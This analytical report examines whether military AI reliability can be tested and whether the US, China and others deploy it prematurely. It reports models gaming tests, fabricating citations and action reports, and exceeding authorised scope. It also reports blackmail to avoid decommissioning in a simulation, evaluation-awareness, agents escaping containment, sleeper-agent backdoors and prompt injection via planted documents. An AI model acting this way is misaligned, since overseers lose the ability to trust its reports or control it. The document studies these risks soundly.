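The 3/n rule assumes that inputs are drawn at random, but an enemy looks for inputs that cause failure. Suppose a classifier misses tanks under only 1 in 100,000 possible paint patterns. Random testing would almost certainly not reveal this. An enemy who finds one such pattern can paint it on every tank, and the failure rate against that army could approach 100 per cent. Testers can hire people to attack the system first, but what the testers learn depends on how skilled the attackers are.

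Attacks like the altered panda picture are harder in the field, since an enemy usually can't edit the pixels in someone else's camera. Kuntz describes an attack that needs no such access. An adversary programs its missiles to feint to the right just before impact in every peacetime flight, and the defenders' software learns the pattern. Shortly before invading, the adversary changes the feint to the left.

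That trick could fool people too. But a human crew might adjust after the first miss, while a program with fixed settings would keep aiming to the right until someone changed it.

Attackers can manipulate language models with plain text. In a prompt injection, they hide an instruction in material that the model will process. A captured document, for example, might contain a line telling the model to leave a certain brigade out of its summary. CNAS (2026) warns that enemies may not need access to the system, because they can plant false data in the environment "like cognitive land mines". Existing defences are incomplete. The *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* roundtable described TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme to identify models trained on poisoned data, but still judged the threat widespread.

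### Wrong objectives that produce right answers

*Off Target* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects by having people watch through a camera and rate its attempts. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping, so it earned the reward without picking anything up. This is reward hacking, as in the speedboat example, but here the arm's behavior also fooled the people rating it.

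An agent can learn the wrong objective even when its reward is correct. In another experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

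More trials of the same kind would not have exposed the problem; somebody had to think of moving the coin. An agent that had learned "go right" perfectly would have passed 3,000 or 3 million trials on the original courses, and the 3/n rule would have given a small upper bound on its failure rate that held only for courses with the coin on the right. An air-defence program might likewise learn from a military exercise that anything low and fast is hostile, because the organisers never sent a civilian aircraft through. CNAS raises the broader possibility that a system trained for tactical success would disregard the risk of escalation.

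Large language models have shown related behaviour in ordinary work. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed the tests for a programming task so that it appeared to have succeeded, even when told not to. In conversations chosen to represent real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes produced fake citations, or reports of actions it had not taken. CNAS attributes this behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which developers have used much more since late 2024.

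Training on human ratings can also make a system less reliable. Kuntz cites a study in which people disliked it when a chatbot admitted that it did not know an answer. After training on their ratings, the chatbot admitted this less often and gave more wrong answers. An intelligence analyst would often prefer to be told that the system does not know.

Both of those models date from 2025. CNAS reports that later OpenAI and Anthropic releases misbehaved less than some earlier models that were particularly prone to reward hacking, even though the later releases were more capable. Kuntz suggests limiting the damage from wrong objectives by confining a targeting program to a set area and period, or by making it check back with an operator at regular intervals. Such limits can make a failure less harmful even when nobody knows how likely it is.

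### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a system behaving in use as it did in the test, but frontier models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more.

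A model can mention a test without changing its behaviour because of it, and suppressing parts of a network may disturb other things too. Still, the result suggests that the ordinary test scores were too favourable. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials but shows signs of recognising the test in 80 per cent of them. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If it recognised some of those 600 as tests without showing it, the upper bound is higher still.

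Developers were still dealing with the problem a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training.

Someone could also hide a failure on purpose. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. According to CNAS, the models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The experiment shows that a saboteur with access to training could plant a failure that ordinary testing would miss. It is not evidence that such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers put it there deliberately.

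Testers can sometimes catch deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. CNAS warns governments not to reject models simply because bad intentions appear there. Developers might respond by training models to stop writing such intentions down, which could leave the behaviour in place and make it harder to find.

Armed forces could build tests that look more like real operations, but CNAS found only limited research on whether military settings make models more or less likely to misbehave.

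### Updates that make earlier tests obsolete

A test result applies to the specific version of a system that was tested. OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how quickly such a result can go out of date.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it described a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the 3/n rule applies here too. No failures in 100 trials, for instance, would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

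OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but had shelved it by the end of September. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

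GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. According to Digital Trends, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was hard to get a model to work past obstacles and still stay within its limits. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable update will also be more reliable.

The case also supports testing, since OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). An armed force that had spent those two months testing GPT-6 would then have had to choose between an older model it had tested and a newer one it had not.

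Even a comparison between two fixed versions can depend on who does the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute stressed that its attacks were simulations. OpenAI's test had ranked the two models the other way round. Both results may be correct, because the tasks were different. But a cyber command that had seen only one result would have misjudged how the models compared on the other tasks.

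### Comparing a system with the alternative

Armed forces have always relied on weapons and people that sometimes fail. In 1991 a software error in a Patriot battery's timing system let through an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS cites these cases as failures of conventional technology. It would be odd to reject a learning system for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if the crew it replaced did worse.

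This objection is right about the standard, and it can make testing much easier. If soldiers are known to misidentify one vehicle in 20 under certain conditions, about 60 trials without an error under the same conditions are enough to show that a program does better. If soldiers misidentify only one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 such trials.

But equal averages can hide different risks. A thousand drones running the same classifier may all make the same mistake at once, unlike a thousand soldiers, whose mistakes will differ. People may also cope better than machines when conditions change, in which case a comparison on a training range would overstate the machine's relative reliability.

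Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should shift their attention from a model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" within a team of people and machines. A mediocre model can be useful to officers who know when to ignore it. But testers would then have to measure the whole team, which takes far longer than running software overnight, and repeat the work when new officers arrive.

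Other critics think that the alarming results come from artificial tests. In June 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, where a model faced decommissioning and discovered that an executive was having an affair, leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the researchers accepted that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many cues. CNAS agrees that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems, but it argues that a failure in a contrived case still limits how much assurance developers can offer.

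The critics are right that such results do not estimate how often a model will misbehave in use. Neither does the 48 per cent in OpenAI's scope test, which used difficult or impossible tasks and left out the production safeguards. But artificial tests can also understate the risk when models recognise that they are being tested. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* notes that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) criticised both supporters and opponents of military AI for making claims that need more evidence, as both sides do in this dispute.

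### Where reliability can be shown

Armed forces can measure reliability well when the task is narrow, the conditions are stable and someone can check the answers. Israel's Iron Dome, which tracks incoming missiles and launches interceptors at those heading for populated areas, reportedly stops 90 per cent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers. Its operators can measure this regardless of how much of its software is learned, because they have had many real attacks in which to count failures, and the flight of a short-range missile follows the same physics each time. But Kuntz points out that enough missiles arriving at once would overwhelm any such system, so the figure depends on the size of the attack.

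Kuntz also accepts a lower standard for programs that search video for possible roadside bombs, because analysts review the results without severe time pressure. An agency can count false alarms as analysts reject them, and estimate misses by having people watch a random sample of the footage the program did not flag. It would have to keep checking as bomb-makers changed their methods, but the work is routine.

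Physical trials may also become cheaper. CNAS argued in 2025 that the Pentagon should adapt its test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle does not put a crew at risk. That would let testers run more trials and try harsher conditions, but the trials still would not include an enemy's next countermeasure.

Plans and forecasts are much harder to check than identifications. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can eventually go and look. If it recommends attacking from the north, the commander carries out one plan and never sees how the others would have turned out. A good plan may fail through bad luck and a poor one may succeed, so testers can't judge the program simply by counting failures.

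Kuntz's largest example is a network that would identify targets across a whole theatre of war, assign weapons to them and perhaps fire. She thinks the United States may need such a network to deter China, and she opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. But she says armed forces should not use algorithms to identify targets for the network until they have tools to predict the algorithms' accuracy and robustness. She would also keep generative AI out of the network for now, because its errors are too hard to predict.

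The premise that nobody can yet establish how learning systems will perform in war is therefore too broad. The case for it is weak for a video-search tool whose users check its output, and for other narrow systems with a long record under steady conditions. The case is much stronger for target recognition in places where nobody has tested it and against an enemy who adapts. It is strongest for general-purpose agents, because users keep giving them new tasks and developers may replace them before testers finish.

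## Whether the United States is fielding AI ahead of testing

The argument's second premise is that armed forces often deploy systems whose reliability is hard to show, without waiting for better evidence or limiting the systems to jobs where mistakes do little harm. The United States is the best-documented case, although its officials have been more willing to publish user numbers than error rates.

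### What counts as premature deployment

A deployment is premature when an armed force relies on a system before anyone has established its failure rate to the standard its role requires. Suppose a commander needs a target classifier to be wrong less than once in 100 uses. Sixty trials without an error rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 20, so fielding the classifier on that evidence would be premature. The deployment would still have been premature if the classifier later proved to be wrong only once in 1,000 uses.

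In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported several failures at Anduril, a US maker of autonomous weapons. More than a dozen uncrewed boats running its software had failed in a Navy exercise off California in May, and a test of its drone interceptor had started a fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development. The company has a good case, because people run tests to find out how often a system fails. The boats' failure would be evidence of premature deployment only if the Navy went on to rely on them without establishing that the fault was fixed.

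Limited use under supervision is different too. Army Cyber Command has been building a workforce of AI agents since April 2026, at first for roles such as data engineering. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person was still in the loop for all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Staff check the agents daily and plan to let them do more alone as they prove reliable. Agents don't need to be very reliable while someone checks everything they do, and those checks build the record of failures that testers need. The deployment would become premature if the command stopped checking before that record was long enough. The Army already wants to go further with Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that detect and respond to attacks on Army networks autonomously.

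Commanders may also accept a risk knowingly, as when an officer launches a drone that she knows misses three times in ten. An officer who has no idea how often it misses may still be right to launch it. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) points out that for a nation fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. The second officer's launch is still premature by this definition, which depends on what people knew at the time, but some premature deployments are justified.

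Outsiders can often see that an armed force is using a system, but they rarely see its test records. A lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that nobody ran the tests.

### The memorandum of January 2026

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told senior leaders in an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January to turn the department into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins".

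Hegseth's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment or estimate either risk. If he meant alignment as AI researchers do, he was accepting systems that may pursue the wrong objective. But the sentence comes between remarks about adoption rates and reporting, so he may have meant agreement among the department's offices.

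He also ordered the department's AI office to arrange with vendors that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing what to buy. The order doesn't oblige anyone to deploy a model that has failed its tests, but 30 days leaves little time for some kinds of testing. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 on a single task takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Testers might finish in a day if software can mark the answers. But if an expert needs an hour to judge each answer, as could easily happen with intelligence summaries, the work would occupy about 19 experts full-time for the month. That would cover only one task, and the testing would have to be repeated for the next release.

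Hegseth also ordered a "wartime approach to blockers". He listed areas where blockers must be removed, including data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regarded testing rules as part of the problem, though the wording could also be read as an order to remove whatever gets in the way of testing. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements.

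The board may waive only non-statutory requirements and has to refer other obstacles upwards. Steckler notes that US law requires weapons, equipment and munitions to undergo field testing under realistic combat conditions, so the board cannot waive that testing for a new missile. Hegseth also did not waive the law of armed conflict. The clause he wanted in AI contracts allows the department "any lawful use" of a model, which removes the vendor's restrictions but leaves the legal ones in place.

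The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is less secure than a law because it is department policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress. According to Steckler, the administration had not rescinded it by August 2026. The testing law gives less protection where software changes every few weeks.

There is a reasonable argument for Hegseth's approach. He wanted units to try AI in the field, report back within days and get improved versions quickly. Laboratory tests do not reliably predict how systems will perform in war, as the examples of distribution shift show, so early use by soldiers may teach developers more than another year of trials. One of his seven "pace-setting projects" is also meant to improve simulation.

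Learning by fielding depends on users being able to see the failures. If a drone crashes because of jamming, its crew will report it. If a targeting program marks the wrong house, the error may never be discovered, because the people who could correct the record are dead or on the other side. Learning by fielding is therefore best suited to systems whose mistakes are obvious and do little harm.

The incentives in the memorandum also favour adoption over scrutiny. Hegseth asked for monthly reports on the speed of deployment, and he wanted future funding to depend mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Measures of mission impact could include errors, but he did not ask for a failure rate. An office whose funding depends on usage has little reason to look hard for faults that would put users off.

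An order to hurry isn't proof that anybody hurried, however. For that one has to look at what the department has fielded.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

GenAI.mil has spread very quickly, partly because some users were required to use it. Military Times reported that the Navy made it the mandatory platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified work and told its commands to move to it by 30 April 2026.

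The Pentagon's figure for daily AI use looks exaggerated. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But the Department of War counted just over 1.6 million people who had used the platform at all in its first six months. It also counted "tens of millions" of prompts over that period, which is at most about 60 per person, or two or three a week.

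By the end of August, 1.7 million people had used the platform at least once. Graham reported more users than that, 2 million, for a single week in September. The platform had added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini on 31 August, which may have brought in many new users. The department may also have changed how it counts.

These numbers can't be used to tell whether the deployment was premature. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) mentions filling out travel forms as one task for ChatGPT. The traveller can check the form, and a mistake would do little harm, so this use needs hardly any testing. But Military Times reports that an OpenAI official also suggested using the model to plan disaster responses and to reconcile supply and maintenance records. An error in a maintenance record could put a faulty aircraft in the air.

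The same chatbot can thus be ready for one job but not another. According to Military Times, the Navy's guidance restricts the data that people may enter, such as health information. This protects privacy but doesn't stop anyone from using the model for a task it often fails at.

The rollout of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is evidence against the view that the United States is fielding AI with reckless haste. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the project on 9 February. In June the company expected to launch in July (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*). Staff got access on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

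This looks much slower than Hegseth's 30-day target, though the comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT was the platform's first OpenAI product, and later versions may pass through faster once the connection exists. Contracts and engineering may also account for some of the delay. More importantly, even seven months of security testing would not show how often ChatGPT gets a maintenance record wrong.

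Much less is public about the classified networks, where the riskier jobs are. In March, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on these networks, subject to three "red lines" on their use, as Edwards reported. In May, the Pentagon made agreements with eight firms for the same networks. Anthropic is in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in September a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

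An agreement to install a model is little evidence of the role it will play. Hegseth's memorandum gives some idea of the ambition, since another of his pace-setting projects is to develop agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). He asked for first demonstrations within six months. Demonstrations are trials, so calling the agents prematurely deployed would require evidence of operational use.

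### Maven and the war on Iran

US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir, to speed up their targeting in the 2026 war in Iran. Steckler puts the number of targets struck in the first 38 days at more than 13,000, or about 340 a day.

Maven has been in development since 2017 and has mostly relied on computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. More recently, its makers added frontier language models. Steckler cites an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, as saying that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, the official said, and adding Anthropic's Claude to streamline the operators' work raised it to 5,000.

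Processing 5,000 targets a day means processing one every 17 seconds around the clock, although many people can work on different targets at once. That is about 15 times the number of targets that US forces struck each day, so processing a target doesn't mean attacking it. The figure measures speed, not accuracy, since a system could process 5,000 targets a day with very few errors or with hundreds. Steckler himself warns against confusing activity with success, and compares the count of strikes in Iran to the count of sorties in Vietnam.

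The worst known case of civilian harm in his account is an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. The strike is under formal investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, insists that his forces follow the law of armed conflict "to a T".

AI sped up targeting in this war, and a strike hit a school full of children. Steckler does not report that AI selected or misidentified the school, and any claim that it did remains an allegation. A program may have misread an image, but an analyst may equally have relied on an old record of the building, or the weapon may have missed a different target. AI could also have contributed indirectly, by producing so many targets that people checked each one less carefully. That would be a failure of the whole targeting process even if the software made no mistake about the school.

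If the investigators find that Maven marked the school as a military building, that would show a serious failure, but not how often Maven fails. The public knows of 13,000 strikes but has no reliable count of how many hit targets that Maven had misidentified, because journalists find out about a bombed school but seldom about a warehouse that the software wrongly labelled an arms depot. To estimate the rate, someone would have to take a random sample of the targets and establish what was really there. They would also have to do the same for targets that people had picked without AI, to tell whether Maven had made errors more or less common.

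Maven is still the strongest candidate for a premature deployment by the United States. Its mistakes can kill many people, and adding language models changed the system, so earlier experience with its computer vision covers only part of it. But that experience goes back years, and the Pentagon may have classified error rates for the version it used. The public evidence falls well short of what Maven's role requires, but without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon's own evidence did too. There is similar uncertainty about the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude reportedly played a part in it, but Steckler notes that it is unclear what Claude did.

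### Drones and the planned command for them

The United States has fielded few autonomous weapons, which are where most people would expect to find untested AI. Steckler finds that drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then.

Most of those were Switchblades, small drones that loiter and then dive at a target. According to Steckler, the Switchblade performed badly in Ukraine because limits in its initial testing left it unprepared for the electronic warfare there. This is close to the pattern the premise describes, since soldiers depended on a weapon that its makers had not tested under the conditions it met. It isn't good evidence about machine learning, however, because jamming can also defeat drones that don't use machine learning.

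The US military also fielded earlier equipment before testing it adequately. Steckler recalls that it rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where the rifle was highly prone to failure, and issued untested body armour to soldiers in the early 2000s. Learning systems may be harder to test than rifles.

A more recent weapon shows how fast the Pentagon can now move. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as 15 employees, won a contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler treats this as a success for small, specialised firms, which it may well be. Judging whether the deployment was premature would require knowing what tests the drone passed in those months.

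Hegseth wants the rest of the force to move at roughly this speed. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department had approved the command's mission by 2 December. It intended to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

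The command does not yet exist, and setting it up requires authority from Congress. Officials were due to discuss its powers over buying equipment with Congress by the end of December, and said Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if legislation did not come. The milestones Vincent lists cover staffing, legal powers and instructions to the services, but no weapons tests. This is normal for a new headquarters and does not make the command a premature deployment. The command could affect later deployments, depending on whether the people responsible for fielding drones quickly also decide when a drone has passed testing.

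### Why adoption is slower than the orders

Steckler's study is the most detailed case against the premise. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, engineers and people with experience of the war in Ukraine. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. A system has to get past most of these before the military can use it, which makes premature use less likely.

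Testing alone can take many years. In 2012 the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in response to an urgent request. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after further development and assessment. THAAD, a missile-defence system, began testing in 1995 and entered service in 2008. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the early test failures. Testing kept that flawed early version from reaching troops.

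Troops can also refuse what headquarters sends them. A defence official told Steckler that one warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in 2024, because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. Some Army units deployed without the Shadow, an ageing drone that was supposed to work alongside Apache helicopters, because they had more reliable aircraft. People whose lives depend on a system have good reason to distrust it, and writers about arms races tend to overlook this safeguard.

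This safeguard weakens when an error would harm someone else. A failed update would have harmed the captain's own ship, but an officer who approves targets from a distant headquarters is in no danger if the program picks the wrong building.

Steckler's evidence is also mainly about drones, which he treats as a case study of the wider obstacles and as one of the hardest challenges. He expects software-only tools to be easier to build and spread, and he reports that AI is already used increasingly in intelligence and targeting. An update to Maven doesn't depend on the factories and batteries that limit a drone fleet. His study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the United States is fielding untested drones in large numbers, but it offers less reassurance about decision-support software.

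Steckler thinks a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of these barriers, because political leaders would shorten reviews and officers at every level would accept new tools. Some technical and industrial limits would remain. But the careful testing done in peacetime may be least dependable in the war that the premise is about.

He recommends that the Pentagon modernise testing and oversight rather than remove every barrier, and that it spend more on test ranges and on teams that attack a system to find its faults. He argues for this partly because soldiers will not use systems they don't trust. He worries that the department is doing the opposite, having ordered deep cuts to its testing office in 2025.

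### Slow programmes that skip tests

Scharre has argued that the Pentagon can be slow without being thorough, using the F-35 fighter as his example. Steckler puts the programme's record at over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Yet the Pentagon began buying the aircraft years before it had finished flight-testing it, and then had to modify jets it had already accepted.

Delays in development can lead a programme to skip tests. A ten-year programme might allow eight years for development and two for testing. If development takes eleven years and the government extends the deadline to twelve, only one year is left for testing. Testing is vulnerable because it comes near the end, when money is running out and people have been promising the system for years.

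The length of a programme is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested the result. Seven months of preparation for ChatGPT and seven years for the Fire Scout helicopter both look slow, but the Navy spent much of those seven years finding out whether the helicopter worked.

National-security practitioners seem to recognise both problems. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

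Respondents mostly thought the government was too slow. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent chose speed of response, the most common answer. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. The researchers also asked what would hold back AI in the armed forces. About a quarter of the answers were about slow and outdated procurement, and many others were about a culture that avoids risk.

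A distinct group of respondents called the AI systems of mid-2026 error-prone and wanted them to assist human experts without replacing them. One complained that companies claim everything is possible while their models "fail drastically" in national-security work. Others said the government has no independent way to test AI and has to take vendors' claims on faith. These points came from open-ended questions, and the researchers do not give percentages, so it is unclear how many respondents shared them.

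The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, and just under a third of those they invited took part. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, supported the work. People who worry about AI may well have been more likely to respond. The survey also measures opinion. A former official may know firsthand that her office had no way to test a model, but her impression that models often fail does not establish how often they do.

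The two complaints are compatible, because a department can take years to buy a system and still have nobody who can independently check whether it works. If the respondents are right about both, faster procurement alone would make premature deployment more common, because the department would receive systems sooner and still be unable to test them.

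## Whether China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel are fielding AI ahead of testing

Outsiders can read the Pentagon's memoranda and interview its officers, but they know much less about other states that use AI in war. For China they have mostly procurement notices and official writing, for Russia and Ukraine battlefield reporting and manufacturers' claims, and for Israel a leak that the army disputes. The test of premature deployment is the same as for the United States.

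### What the Chinese military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases: adding machinery, linking it through networks, and applying AI, which it calls "intelligentization". In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third phase. Its strategists hope to gather more data than an enemy, decide faster, and strike weak points such as communications centres. But Bresnick (2024) noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on how intelligentized warfare would work.

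The best public evidence of what the PLA wants comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. PLA buyers asked for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, find American ships and submarines, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They were also very interested in decision-support systems, partly because the PLA does not trust the judgement of its own officers.

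Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no orders for major weapons and think that many of the projects were prototypes, so the short deadlines don't necessarily mean the PLA was rushing AI into use. A prototype becomes a premature deployment only if units come to rely on it untested, and the notices don't show what happened after the PLA signed the contracts. Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how the systems performed in tests or in operations.

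The notices are also unrepresentative. The PLA published them to attract companies it had not worked with before, so they overrepresent commercial software and leave out everything secret. They have since disappeared from the internet, which makes the findings hard for others to check.

Chinese language models appear in newer procurement notices. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gives away models that anyone can run on their own computers, which suits an army that wants to keep its data private. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months asked for tools built on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the total, since the website that posted them carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown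 had seen.

CSET analysts went further in April 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* says that the Chinese military "is actively adopting" commercial models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. The evidence was again requests to deploy such models, which are good evidence of intent, but "adopting" is a slightly stronger claim.

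The most recent details come from an investigation published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA wanted a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu for an office network in 2024. In January 2026 it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computers. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

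The office network and the cyber range are low-risk uses. A command system is more worrying, but servers that can run two rival models may mean only that the buyer had not yet chosen between them.

Companies and inventors make bolder claims. According to chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, the Chinese firm DataExa offers a military language model for planning missions and allocating forces. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found a patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. But a sales page is written to sell the product, and a patent application can cover something nobody has built.

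China's strongest candidate for premature deployment is a "digital chief of staff" developed at the National University of Defense Technology. It combines a language model with live battlefield data to tell commanders what they most need to find out. The developers compared it with five officers, averaging 12 years' service, in a simulated beach landing. Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the system let the command team act 43 per cent faster and recalled vital data with over 90 per cent accuracy under heavy jamming. The PLA has reportedly put it into battalion-level command.

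None of these figures measures whether the advice was good. A staff that decides 43 per cent faster may still decide badly, and accurate recall is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from the data. Five officers is also a very small sample. Even if the system had clearly beaten all five, it could still lose up to 45 per cent of such contests, by the arithmetic used earlier for clean test runs. The researchers admit that it struggles with a commander who has no record of past decisions. Its makers trained it for beach landings and have not tested it widely in cities or mountains, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*.

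If battalions rely on this system and the published trial is the main evidence that it works, the deployment is premature. Both conditions are uncertain, because "put into battalion-level command" could describe anything from daily use to a single experimental unit, and the PLA may have run other trials in secret.

### Doubts in Chinese journals and newspapers

Chinese officers and scholars publish more doubts about military AI than one might expect under censorship. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers worried that AI systems were unreliable, hard to explain and easy to fool. They feared these systems might kill civilians, fire on their own side or start a war by mistake.

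PLA writers were particularly concerned about data. Some at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records were still on paper. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has hardly any combat data, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Others wrote that even in a war, deception and confusion would make it hard to label the data correctly. These PLA writers had identified the same problem of distribution shift in their own forces.

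The writers were also unhappy with testing. Some noted that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Others complained of high costs and a lack of standards. Several wanted each part of a system tested by itself and then as part of the whole, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

Bresnick warns against taking these claims at face value, because many of the authors do not belong to the PLA and may not know what it has. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because Chinese authors risk their careers by criticising the armed forces openly. This is sensible, but it may exaggerate the problem, since engineers everywhere recommend better standards. Most of the authors still favoured building the systems.

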